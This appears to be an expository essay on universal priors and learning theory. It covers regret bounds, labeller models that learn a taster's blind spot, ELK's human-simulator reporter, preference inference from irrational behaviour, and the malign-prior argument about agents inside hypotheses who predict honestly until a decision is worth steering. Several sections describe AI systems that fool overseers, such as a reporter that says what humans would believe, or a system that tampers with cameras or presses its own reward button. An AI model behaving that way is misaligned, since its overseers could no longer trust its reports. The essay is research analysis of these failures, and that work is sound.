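An advantage of the finite-class result is that the learner no longer needs labels after 70,000 examples. Its error on new inputs will probably be below 1 percent, as long as they come from the same source as the examples. The brightness rule in the tank parable would satisfy this guarantee and still fail once the weather changed. The limits on the mixture's loss hold for examples in any order and from a changing source, but only while the learner keeps receiving labels.

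With labelled examples, a designer can build the mixture from hypotheses that take the inputs as given and predict only the labels. Chernov and colleagues note that Solomonoff's limit holds unchanged for such a mixture. K then covers only the description length of the labelling rule, including the probabilities of any random errors in the labels, and leaves out the process that supplies the inputs.

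### No sample size fits every hypothesis

Without a maximum program length, the universal class is infinite, and the finite-class formula gives an infinite number of examples. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no finite number is enough, because the class contains every possible labeling of any finite set of inputs.

But we can still obtain a sample size for each hypothesis separately. The finite-class argument divides the permitted risk δ equally among the hypotheses. In the universal class we can divide it according to weight, so that a hypothesis of length K gets a share of 2^(−K) δ. A rule with error ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). This is no more than the rule's share of the risk if its error is at least

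ε = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Since the shares add up to at most δ, the chance that at least one rule fits all m examples and has an error above its own limit is at most δ. Learning theorists call this non-uniform learning, because the number of examples needed depends on which rule is true.

Suppose that after 70,000 examples a learner has found a 500-bit program that fits them all. With 95 percent confidence, the program's error is below 0.5 percent. If the shortest fitting program it has found takes 100,000 bits, the bound is 99 percent, which guarantees almost nothing. The learner can calculate the bound only once it has found a program, so the designer can't tell in advance how many labeled examples to collect.

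Ebtekar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. A learner underfits if no hypothesis in its class fits even the training data, and it overfits if its hypothesis fits the training data much better than new data. A weighted universal class prevents underfitting, but it can't guarantee against overfitting unless the weights suit the problem. The 100,000-bit program may overfit, because it fits every training example but may still be wrong about most new ones.

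### When the errors come and how much they matter

The limits on the mixture's total error don't determine when the errors occur. For independent examples from a simple class, accuracy typically improves in proportion to the square root of their number, so tasting 10,000 papayas gives the share of tasty ones to within about one percentage point. Chernov and colleagues point out that for a universal class, there is no useful bound of this kind on the error at any particular moment.

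They give the example of a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. They show that the mixture gives the first 1 a probability of at most 2^(−K(l)), up to a constant factor, where K(l) is the description length of l. For most numbers near a million, K(l) is at least about 20 bits. For these l, the mixture therefore gives the first 1 a probability of around one in a million or less, and this single prediction accounts for most of the loss that the bound allows for the whole sequence.

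Rathmanner and Hutter call the convergence rapid because, on noise-free data, the probability of a wrong bit at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. But the exceptions can include the step at which the zeros end. Hutter explains in his 2007 paper that "rapid" here means the number of large errors is limited.

The limits also ignore how much each error matters to the user. Hutter partly addresses this with a result for any loss that ranges from 0 to 1. Let L* be the expected total loss of someone who knows the source and always chooses the best action, and let L be the expected total loss of someone who relies on the mixture. Then

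√L − √L* ≤ √(2K ln 2)

For K = 1,000 the right side is about 37. If L* is a million, L is less than 8 percent higher, which is very good for a weather forecaster or a spam filter. But if L* is zero, L can still be as high as 1,386. If a loss of 1 stands for a patient's death, that guarantee is useless. A limit on the total also can't show when a learner would stop making significant mistakes, which is the standard Taylor and colleagues set.

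### Why the hypotheses never all agree

A learner can avoid serious mistakes by answering only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, as the tank learner does. This works in a small class where a few labels can eliminate most of the rules. In a universal class, the learner has to ask for the label of every new input.

A program can store the labels seen so far, repeat them for those inputs, and give a fixed answer for everything else. For any finite set of examples and any new input, one such program answers yes and another answers no, though both fit the data perfectly.

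If the right rule that the tank learner lacked is computable, a universal class contains it. But the class also adds so many wrong rules that their disagreement no longer indicates real doubt.

Programs that store every label are long, so they have very little weight. But some programs that disagree with the intended concept are hardly longer than the program for the concept itself. If the possible inputs are numbered, one example is the rule "the intended concept, except at input one million". Its program can run the intended concept's program and reverse the answer on input 1,000,000. That number takes 20 bits in binary, plus another 11 to mark its length in the self-delimiting code described earlier. The instructions to compare and reverse add a fixed number of bits. Leaving those instructions aside, the rule with the exception starts with about one two-billionth of the intended concept's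 weight.

Examples of other inputs never change this ratio, because the two rules make the same predictions about them. Only the label for input one million can decide between them. For every other input, there is likewise a rule that makes an exception for that input alone. The learner's past success is not evidence against rules whose exceptions are still untested, because they predicted the earlier labels as well as the rule without exceptions did.

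A cap on program length doesn't solve the problem in practice. Suppose the intended concept takes 1,000 bits, the cap is 1,100 bits and the instructions for an exception take 40 bits. That leaves 60 bits for the number of the input, enough for any number up to about 140 trillion. The learner's hypotheses would disagree about each of these inputs until the learner saw its label. Yet the finite-class formula requires only about 77,000 examples to reach an error of 1 percent.

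The two figures are consistent because the formula concerns average error. If 140 trillion inputs are equally likely, a rule that is wrong about one of them has an error far below 1 percent, so it counts as a success under the formula. Whether such a rule is good enough depends on the consequences of getting that one input wrong. A less demanding learner could ignore hypotheses with very little weight, which a later section examines.

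### Whether background knowledge makes K small

Defenders of universal priors can reply that the relevant K is much smaller than it seems. A million bits is about 125,000 characters, or some 20,000 words. Describing a tasty papaya might take that much or more for a machine that knows nothing about fruit, colours or people, but a sentence may be enough for someone who already knows about them.

Chernov and colleagues prove a version of this claim. Suppose that the learner has already seen data x. From then on, its regret relative to the true source μ is at most

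K(μ | x) + K(length of x) + constant

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can consult x. Their example is a source that shows the same picture every time. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits per pixel contains about 6.3 million bits. If its pixels are random, the original bound allows about that many errors. After the first picture, however, the new bound allows only a constant, since "repeat the last picture" is a very short program.

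The same theorem gives an idealised account of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text before it sees any labels for its task. Suppose the text has a billion bits and shortens the description of the labelling rule from a million bits to 1,000. Specifying the text's length takes about 41 bits, so the remaining loss is at most about 1,041 bits plus the constant. If the labels are noise-free, the mixture will assign the true label a probability of 99 percent or less at most about 72,000 times, ignoring the constant, compared with 69 million times under the original bound.

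The learner still needs this information, but it now gets most of it from text, which is much cheaper to collect than labels. Young proves a similar result for a collection of separate texts. The total extra loss is less than the base-2 logarithm of one over the prior weight of the process that generated them, so the average extra loss per text goes to zero as the collection grows. If that weight is 2^(−1,000,000), the average over a billion texts is less than a thousandth of a bit. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly allow the background string q to contain a model's training data or its trained weights.

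These results concern incomputable mixtures, and no theorem shows that a trained network uses its training data nearly as well. The results also don't show that the intended concept is short given the data. Nobody can compute K. Any program we find for a concept gives an upper limit, but we have no such program for most of the concepts people care about. The best evidence is that people can often teach each other a new concept with a few examples, which suggests that many concepts are short relative to what people already know. A model trained on text may not have the same knowledge.

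More data also help only if they make the concept easier to specify. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's fictional library of every possible 410-page book. The library contains a perfect description of any concept that fits in 410 pages. But directions to the right book would be as complex as its text, so access to the library would not reduce K.

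Even in the best case, background knowledge shortens the wrong hypotheses as well as the intended one, so it doesn't bring them closer to agreement. If the intended concept now takes 1,000 bits instead of a million, "the intended concept, except at input one million" takes at most 1,031 bits plus the instructions for making the exception. The learner may need almost a thousand times fewer labels to predict well, but if it waits until all the hypotheses agree, it will still request a label for every new input.

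## Checking whether the simplest hypothesis is the intended one

A learner that waits for all its hypotheses to agree never answers a new question by itself, so a usable learner has to act on the hypotheses with the most weight. Its designers then need to know what those hypotheses are. With a universal class, they can be fairly sure that some hypothesis predicts the labels, but the convergence theorem does not support the separate claim that the learner will end up using the intended concept.

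In many tasks, the data record the same thing the user wants to predict. A weather forecaster who wants to predict tomorrow's rainfall reading can learn from past rainfall readings. But an importer who trains a machine to pick papayas wants fruit that tastes good, and the data contain only what a taster said about the fruit.

### Prior odds that no data can change

For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the odds

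P(h₁ | x) / P(h₂ | x) = [P(x | h₁) / P(x | h₂)] × 2^(K(h₂) − K(h₁))

If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, as the intended concept and a copy of it with one untested exception do, the bracketed ratio equals one. If one hypothesis is 50 bits shorter, about six characters of text, the odds in its favor are then 2⁵⁰ to one, or about 10¹⁵ to one, even after a billion labels.

In the tank parable, a universal class contains both the rule about tanks and the rule about brightness, so a designer who checked only for realizability would approve the learner. But a program that measures brightness is surely much shorter than one that recognises tanks. If it were only 50 bits shorter, the brightness rule would have all but about 10⁻¹⁵ of the two rules' combined weight. More pictures taken in the same weather would not change this, because both rules predict the same labels for them.

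One correct label for an American tank in the sun would reverse the odds between the two rules. The mixture would lose about 50 bits on that picture, well within its regret bound, and then recover. The problem therefore arises when that label is missing, wrong, or too late. Which rule is shorter can also depend on the reference machine.

### A taster with a blind spot

Suppose the importer's taster mislabels 1 percent of papayas, and always for the same reason. She calls fruit of a certain deep orange tasty when it is sour. The intended concept on its own gives her first mistake a probability of zero and drops out, so it needs an allowance for error. The best it can do is to give the correct label a probability of 99 percent every time. Its average loss per label is then

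0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits

The intended hypothesis competes with a labeller model, which predicts the labels a person will give, mistakes included. An exact labeller model has no prediction loss, but its program must also describe the labeller's blind spot. If that makes the program 500 bits longer, and the intended hypothesis loses 0.081 bits per label, the labeller model catches up after 500/0.081 labels, or about 6,200.

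| Labels seen | Loss of the concept with noise, in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81 | 2 × 10¹²⁶ to 1 for the intended concept |
| 5,000 | 404 | 8 × 10²⁸ to 1 for the intended concept |
| 6,200 | 501 | 2 to 1 for the labeller model |
| 10,000 | 808 | 5 × 10⁹² to 1 for the labeller model |

More data of the same kind therefore make the problem worse. This follows from the convergence theorem, because the taster is the true source of the labels.

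Careful labelling delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it. If the taster errs on one papaya in a thousand, the labeller model takes over after about 44,000 labels. The labeller model doesn't have to be exact, either. If it specifies only that her mistakes all fall among the tenth of papayas with the deepest colour, and that she mislabels one in ten of those, it loses 0.047 bits per label and takes over after about 14,800 labels. The intended concept keeps its lead only if no hypothesis can predict the mistakes at all.

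Background knowledge may make the crossover happen after fewer labels. A model trained on a large body of text has had to learn a lot about people to predict what they write. If that reduces the extra length of the labeller model to 50 bits, about 620 labels are enough to reach the crossover.

An importer might accept a machine that is wrong exactly when the taster is. The harm grows if the machine also chooses or makes the objects, because it can then concentrate on cases the person gets wrong. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky imagines a system that must put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it the concept, one person places objects on the pedestal and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry. A causal chain runs from the strawberry through her eyes and judgement to the button press that supplies the label. A concept from late in the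 chain covers everything that leads up to it, including errors. If she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a theory of what presses the button can explain the label, but no theory of strawberries can.

Experiments don't show whether the simplest hypothesis is the intended one. If a system makes a convincing plastic strawberry, the labeller will press the button, which confirms the wrong hypothesis. If the system presses the button itself, the result favours "whatever presses the button". Yudkowsky suggests that the system should instead describe the competing concepts to people, or show them a hypothetical case in detail from several angles. He also expects the problem to appear late, since a system can't use a model of the labeller until it understands people well enough to build one.

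### Facts that nobody can check

Someone could cut the strawberry open and correct the label. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) considers facts that we can't check this way. Suppose a model predicts very well what Alice will say next. We can train it to do this by comparing its predictions with what she says. The model may also represent in detail what she is thinking, but we can't train it to report her thoughts in the same way, because we have no correct answers to compare its reports with.

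Information that can't be checked directly can still be accessible, because the simplest model that answers the checkable questions may also answer some uncheckable ones correctly. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow by simulating physics might predict next year with the same program. People who rely on a universal prior hope that the shortest hypothesis that fits the data will also be correct about everything else.

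For Alice's thoughts this is much less likely. A model that predicts her speech doesn't need a part that translates its representation of her thoughts into plain words, so adding one takes extra bits. The model could instead be extended to answer questions about her by working out which answer the trainers will rate highest and giving that. This extension may be much shorter, since the model can already predict what people say and only has to apply this ability to the trainers.

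The trainers could penalise answers that are implausible or contradict each other. This rules out a model that only predicts speech, but the second extension gives whichever answers score best under the trainers' rules, so it passes every test they devise. It gives correct answers to the questions they can check. The two hypotheses may therefore agree on all the data, and there is a reason to expect the wrong one to be shorter. This is unproven because nobody has measured the length of either addition.

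### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes this worry more precise. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks the same.

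The predictor must represent the difference somewhere, since it has to work out why the camera will keep showing a diamond. The task is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The designers can train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in the hard ones.

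To see what might go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each has probabilities that depend on certain others. Two reporters then do equally well in training:

- The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the person distinguishes only "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's position and picks the description that matches.
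- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

When a thief has replaced the diamond with a picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. The simulator is a labeller model, so, as with the taster, a few predictable mistakes in the training answers would give it a lower loss than the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because training can produce the simulator even if every label is right.

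They look for any case, however unlikely, in which a proposed training method would produce the wrong reporter. Such a counterexample shows that the training method comes with no guarantee, though not that it would fail in practice. The lack of a guarantee matters to someone judging a learner whose designers claim one.

### Why a program need not mark the concept

The translator may be hard to find even though the predictor already contains the facts, because a program's weight doesn't depend on whether it has a distinct part that stands for diamonds, or on where that part is.

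Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In their example, people living in this world can see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. These people explain the changing totals in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally.

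The predictor has learned the true rules. It keeps a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid and discards the histories that don't fit the totals. Its program contains the rules and a starting distribution, but no objects. To answer a question about an object, a direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object and look for it in the histories. The human simulator stores only how people think the object behaves. A pattern in a box of 100 by 100 cells takes up to 10,000 bits, whereas "moves two cells per step" takes the same few bits however large the object is. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is therefore the shorter program.

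Realizability holds in this world. The predictor has the true rules, and every object corresponds to a definite pattern in its histories. But the translator's extra bits don't improve any prediction, so a prior over predictors gives no reason to include them. A prior over reporters may favour the simulator.

### Telling what a person wants from what she does

A designer could have the learner infer what people want from their behavior instead of from labels. But people make mistakes, so the learner has to separate their preferences from their errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that favoring short programs does not separate the two.

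They describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. Biases, forgetfulness and haste are part of the planner. They assume that the learner already knows the person's entire policy π, so that lack of data can't be the problem. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

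Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with the policy π, because the planner might ignore the reward function and return π regardless. To show how much damage this could do, Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues: for any policy the learner adopts, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

Suppose a woman usually eats sweet papayas but sometimes picks a sour one when she is in a hurry. A sensible observer would say that she likes sweet fruit and is careless under pressure. Three much cruder pairs give exactly the same behaviour:

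- She wants nothing (R is zero everywhere), and her planner always returns π.
- She wants to do precisely what she does at each moment, sour papayas included, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates precisely what she does at each moment, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these takes only a few more bits to describe than π. No compatible pair can be much shorter than π, because running its planner on its reward function produces π. So all three are within a small constant of the length of the shortest compatible pair.

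Another rival to the sensible pair reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back before planning. Under this pair, the woman hates sweet fruit and pursues it by mistake, and she is careless in exactly the same ways. If the two sign changes take ten bits, the prior odds between her preferences and their exact opposite are at most about 1,000 to one in either direction. Her behavior can't change these odds, because both pairs predict it equally well.

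The weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the three crude ones. The sensible pair has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what people will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures and even within one person, so π alone doesn't determine it. The conjecture is plausible, but they can't prove it without a formal definition of "sensible". The result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, but both results assume a machine on which operations like changing a sign are short.

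People often agree on how to interpret each other's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. The background string q that Ebtekar and colleagues add to the reference machine might supply such assumptions. It could include many written judgements about what people wanted and when they made mistakes, which might make the sensible pair shorter than its rivals. But the learner would have to accept these judgements as guidance. If it treats them as more behaviour to predict, the same ambiguity applies to them.

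### Labels for the cases that matter

The natural remedy is to collect labels where the hypotheses differ. In the vault, one person could operate the machinery, try to fool the others, and then supply the labels herself. Christiano and colleagues suppose that a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera system. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A simulator of the observer gives the wrong answer, and a direct translator gives the right one.

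But a better simulator would check all hundred. It would make no avoidable mistakes in training. It would fail only when the AI exploits something no person knows about, such as an obscure physical effect that corrupts a memory chip, so no operator could produce a training example of the failure.

AI assistants might then teach people enough to supply those labels too. Christiano and colleagues reply that explaining something may take far more computing power than predicting it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. With a fixed amount of computing power, the predictor may therefore have learned things that even the best-taught labeller doesn't know, and a simulator of that labeller still fits every label.

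Each improvement shrinks the set of cases in which the simulator goes wrong, and for many uses that may be enough. But it is hard to remove enough labelling mistakes. If the intended concept starts 500 bits ahead of an exact labeller model and the learner sees a billion labels, about 18 predictable mistakes cancel the lead. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the effect of such mistakes. The training could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that some other answer is clearly better. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be wrong. Designers could also look for the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter, and recheck or discard them. Christiano and colleagues consider these methods promising, provided that some other feature of the training already favours the translator.

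### Penalties on length and computing time

The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's variables and the person's. But that dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more detailed. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, even the question of how many people are in a room needs a long series of definitions. The simulator's length depends only on the person, so with a detailed enough predictor the simulator is shorter, and a stronger penalty on length favours it over the translator.

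In the taster example, a designer could multiply all description lengths by ten before calculating the weights. The labeller model would then start 5,000 bits behind the intended model instead of 500, and would overtake it after about 62,000 labels. To prevent this permanently, the designer would have to keep increasing the multiplier as the data grows. A length penalty also doesn't distinguish the taster's blind spot from a real fact about fruit. If 1 percent of papayas taste bad for a reason that takes 500 bits to describe, the learner will treat their labels as noise too.

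There is also a loophole if hypotheses' predictions may depend on earlier labels. The ordinary universal mixture belongs to Levin's class and has a fairly short description, so even a heavy penalty lowers its weight only a little. Once it has most of the weight, it learns the blind spot at the ordinary rate. A designer can close the loophole by requiring each hypothesis to assign fixed probabilities to each papaya, regardless of earlier labels.

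Penalizing computing time looks better because the translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what happened in the vault, while the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues answer that if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, consulting them may take more computation than simulating a person, at least when the training questions require only easy reasoning. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them, and both reporters might fail to decode an encrypted message, for example. They consider this counterexample less decisive than the others and leave open whether a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

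A variant penalises the reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator needs the final video. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever notice a theft, and decides only later whether to steal. A reporter that stops once it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is can answer "safe" before the theft happens. It answers sooner than the translator, but it is wrong when the thief steals the diamond unnoticed.

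The designers could also compare answers across similar situations. A human simulator reports tampering that people can see but not the same tampering when it is hidden, so comparing the two cases might reveal the pattern. But a more elaborate bad reporter would choose answers that look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many worlds that fit the video. Its answers vary as required but don't depend on what happened to the diamond.

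Several of these penalties make the simulator's job harder, and combinations of them might work. In 2021, one of the three people who wrote the ARC report estimated that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### Using people's own prior

The remaining option is to replace the prior. One reason to do so is that universal priors contain programs that act as better priors. Suppose a machine's language requires every bit of a program to be written ten times, so that a 1,000-bit hypothesis takes 10,000 bits. A 200-bit interpreter for a language without this repetition would take 2,000 bits, and the hypothesis could then follow in its original 1,000 bits, for a total of 3,000. Because this program is 7,000 bits shorter, nearly all the hypothesis's weight comes from it. The learner then generalises according to the interpreter's language rather than the one its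 designers chose.

An interpreter does no harm, but the inner prior could differ in other ways. For example, it might give weight only to worlds that contain observers, which would exclude most programs and leave more weight for the rest. Designers who want the learner to generalise from beliefs they accept need a prior that no short program can improve on.

One proposal is to use people's judgement as the prior. The learner searches through notes that a person could read instead of through programs. Christiano and colleagues discuss a method of this kind called imitative generalization. A model learns how people would predict the data after adopting a given change to their view of the world, and a search finds the change that leads to the best predictions. In a fuller version, people also judge how plausible each change is before they see the data, and this judgement replaces description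 length in the prior.

For papayas, the winning note might explain that deep orange fruit is often sour but that the taster likes how it looks. This note predicts the labels as well as any model of the labeller. But its reader can tell which part is about the fruit and which is about the taster, whereas a program need not separate the two. The importer can therefore ask the reader which papayas are good (the intended concept), and not only which ones the taster will approve.

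This approach can fail because the best note may be unreadable. It might describe the world in variables that correspond to nothing people recognise, or consist only of an instruction to run an enormous program and copy the output. If the rules allow such notes, the learner is using the universal class again and still needs a way to translate its hypotheses into terms people understand. Forbidding them limits the class to hypotheses people can understand, so the designers can no longer claim that it contains the true source.

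Christiano and colleagues see some hope in the unreadable case. If someone gave us the code of a simulation that contained us, we might recognise which parts of it were people and tables far sooner than we could have discovered the code ourselves. They find it hard to explain how people would know they had found the right correspondence, for any model they might receive.

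## Whether hypotheses containing agents could steer the predictions

Besides the human simulator, a universal class contains programs that generate whole worlds. If agents live in one of those worlds, they might choose when the program's predictions go wrong, whereas the human simulator only repeats people's mistakes. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that such programs could hold most of a universal prior's weight when somebody uses the prior for an important decision. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expands the argument with examples, rough estimates and replies to critics.

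An adversarial hypothesis is a program that predicts well because agents inside it make accurate predictions in order to influence whoever uses the prior. Nobody has to write such a program on purpose, because the class already includes every computable hypothesis.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a learner has to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates the person and the room she sits in. Another simulates the entire universe from its beginning and outputs what she types. Description length doesn't depend on running time, so the second program may be shorter if the universe began in a simple state. But it must also specify where in the universe her keyboard is, and Xu expects that specification to be very complicated.

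A less obvious program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints what she types in their simulation. A roundabout method like this can have a short program. In the language that required every bit to be written ten times, for example, going through an interpreter saved 7,000 bits.

The argument starts from the claim that short programs can generate worlds with agents in them. The Game of Life has very simple rules that lead to complicated behaviour. Xu thinks that evolution is a simple enough regularity to appear in many lawful worlds, and that agents with goals will gradually control more of their surroundings.

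The agents could then work out that their actions affect a universal prior. A program that simulates a world also needs a rule for what to print, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. The inhabitants can't see this rule, but if they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that the program for their world has a noticeable weight, list the simplest output rules and take control of the places those rules would read. In Xu's example, some program simulates our own universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could decide what this program predicts by moving iron. The program's weight is tiny because its output rule is so complicated, but the agents would look for simpler rules and could use many at once.

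Agents inside a hypothesis would have a motive to steer the predictions if someone in another world bases a decision on the prior and the agents care about the outcome. In Xu's extreme case, people ask a learner which program to write and run next. The agents could answer with a program that serves their own values.

Agents inside a hypothesis must first predict correctly if they are to influence a later prediction, because every error lowers their program's weight. They would therefore predict honestly until a prediction came up that was worth changing.

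The argument so far shows only that adversarial hypotheses exist and have positive weight, which is true of every computable hypothesis. The controversial claim is that they outweigh the honest ones, and it depends on how the agents choose their targets. An honest program for a camera's pictures must single out that camera from everything else in the universe that a program could read. Suppose that one possible data source in a quadrillion feeds an important decision. Agents who imitate only those sources, instead of spreading their effort over all of them, save about 50 bits. Their hypothesis then starts with more weight than the honest one if describing their world and their plan takes fewer than 50 bits more than describing our world.

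A program without agents could make the same selection, but its code would have to define what makes a decision important. Agents can work out that definition after the program starts, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

The agents can also concentrate on learners whose reference machine gives the agents' world a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these figures amount to 30 to 40 bits, which would multiply the agents' weight by between a billion and a trillion. He adds that the argument holds if even one sufficiently simple world has inhabitants who want to influence ours, even if most worlds are too complicated or have inhabitants who aren't interested.

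### How short the program for such a world might be

Xu estimates the length of an adversarial hypothesis by using the Game of Life as a stand-in for a world with agents. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte figure because the agents can concentrate on machines that suit them. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in a box of 8 by 8 cells and at most 2 bytes for a rule about which cell to read and when. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

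Xu compares the length of a program for a world with agents with the amount of data a learner would have seen before making an important decision. Those data would show that someone is using a universal prior, on a particular reference machine, for something that matters. Xu estimates that they would amount to a megabyte or more, and concludes that any program that still fits them must be at least a million bytes long. A world with agents would take up at most a thousandth of that, leaving plenty of room to specify agents who care about this particular decision.

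Both figures are very speculative. The weakest part of the smaller estimate is the starting pattern, since Xu calls the 8 by 8 box a non-expert's guess. He mentions a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but these are a long way from intelligent life. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the agents want to influence other worlds and correctly guess how the program reads theirs.

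The megabyte is the size of the raw observations, and the programs that fit them might be much shorter. A million digits of π, for example, take up a lot of space but have a very short program. Xu concedes that this part of his reasoning may be backwards. A reviewer of his post later complained that verbal arguments make it hard to compare the number of simple worlds full of agents with the number of simple worlds where someone uses the prior, and would have liked at least an attempt at numerical estimates of both.

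### Counting the bits on both sides

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares the two kinds of hypothesis more directly. He distinguishes Predictoria, the world in which someone uses the prior, from Adversaria, the world whose inhabitants want to influence it. He quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who assumes that both worlds have the same deterministic laws of physics and differ only in how they began. In this scenario, Adversaria's inhabitants have colonised their universe and built a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria, with hidden machinery that can interfere at crucial moments.

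The learner's observations could come from the real Predictoria or from one of the replicas. The program for the real one has length

K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to Predictoria)

where the pointer specifies the place in the universe from which to read the data. The program for a replica has length

K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the replica)

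The laws add the same complexity to both hypotheses, so they cancel out in the comparison. Adversaria's civilisation, replicas and plans add no complexity, because they all follow from the laws and starting conditions. If the starting conditions are about equally complicated, which hypothesis is simpler depends only on the pointers.

Wyeth adds that the second program also has to specify when the interference happens. The following figures are invented, but they show how sensitive the comparison is:

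| Part of the program | Real Predictoria | Replica in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Starting conditions | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Pointer to the observer | 300 bits | 260 bits |
| Moment of interference | none | 30 bits |
| Total | 900 bits | 890 bits |

With these lengths, the odds are about 1,000 to one that the learner is in a replica. If the pointer to the replica took 280 bits instead of 260, the odds would be about 1,000 to one against. Nobody can estimate these lengths to within 20 bits, or probably even to within several hundred, so we can't use the calculation to determine which hypothesis has more weight. But it does show that an adversarial hypothesis needn't be much longer than an honest one.

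Dai concludes that a trillion replicas would overwhelm the original. One reply under Wyeth's post denies that a trillion simulations carry a trillion times the weight of one. The reply is right if the pointer has to pick out a replica by number, because the number takes about 40 bits, which cuts each replica's weight by a factor of about a trillion (2⁴⁰). In that case, more replicas add weight only if they make some replica easier to point to. Dai's conclusion also requires that civilisations like Predictoria's often become simulators, because otherwise the simulators' worlds would have too little total weight.

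Every day without interference counts against a hypothesis that predicted some, but Dai argues that this might not settle the matter, because the simulators can stop a replica soon after interfering and use its resources to start again from an undisturbed copy. Wyeth thinks the learner would still find out eventually. Moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. At most about a million moments can have self-delimiting descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so no more than about one in a million of the first trillion moments can have them. But description lengths grow very slowly with time, so the expectation of interference could affect the learner for many years, particularly around important events.

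### Why Wyeth partly changed his mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument. He thought that if correct reasoning from the universal prior led a learner to take a simulation seriously, people should take it seriously too, so it would be odd to call it an attack. He changed his mind somewhat after talking with several researchers, including Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He gives most of the credit to Sam Eisenstat.

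He was persuaded by the fact that the universal prior leaves out something we know, which is that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it and runs on a brain or a machine. The prior gives hypotheses that place the observer inside a machine no extra weight over those in which the data come from the interior of a star or a random cloud of dust. A non-adversarial program therefore needs extra bits to point to a sensor attached to a decision-maker. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision-makers, so an adversarial hypothesis avoids most of those bits and gains weight by explaining something that we already knew and that needed no explanation.

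Wyeth compares this to a version of the argument from design. Someone who thinks of his mind as separate from the physical world finds it surprising that he is a thinking being and not a rock. He concludes that a thinking creator probably made the world with him in mind, and that he had better do what this creator wants.

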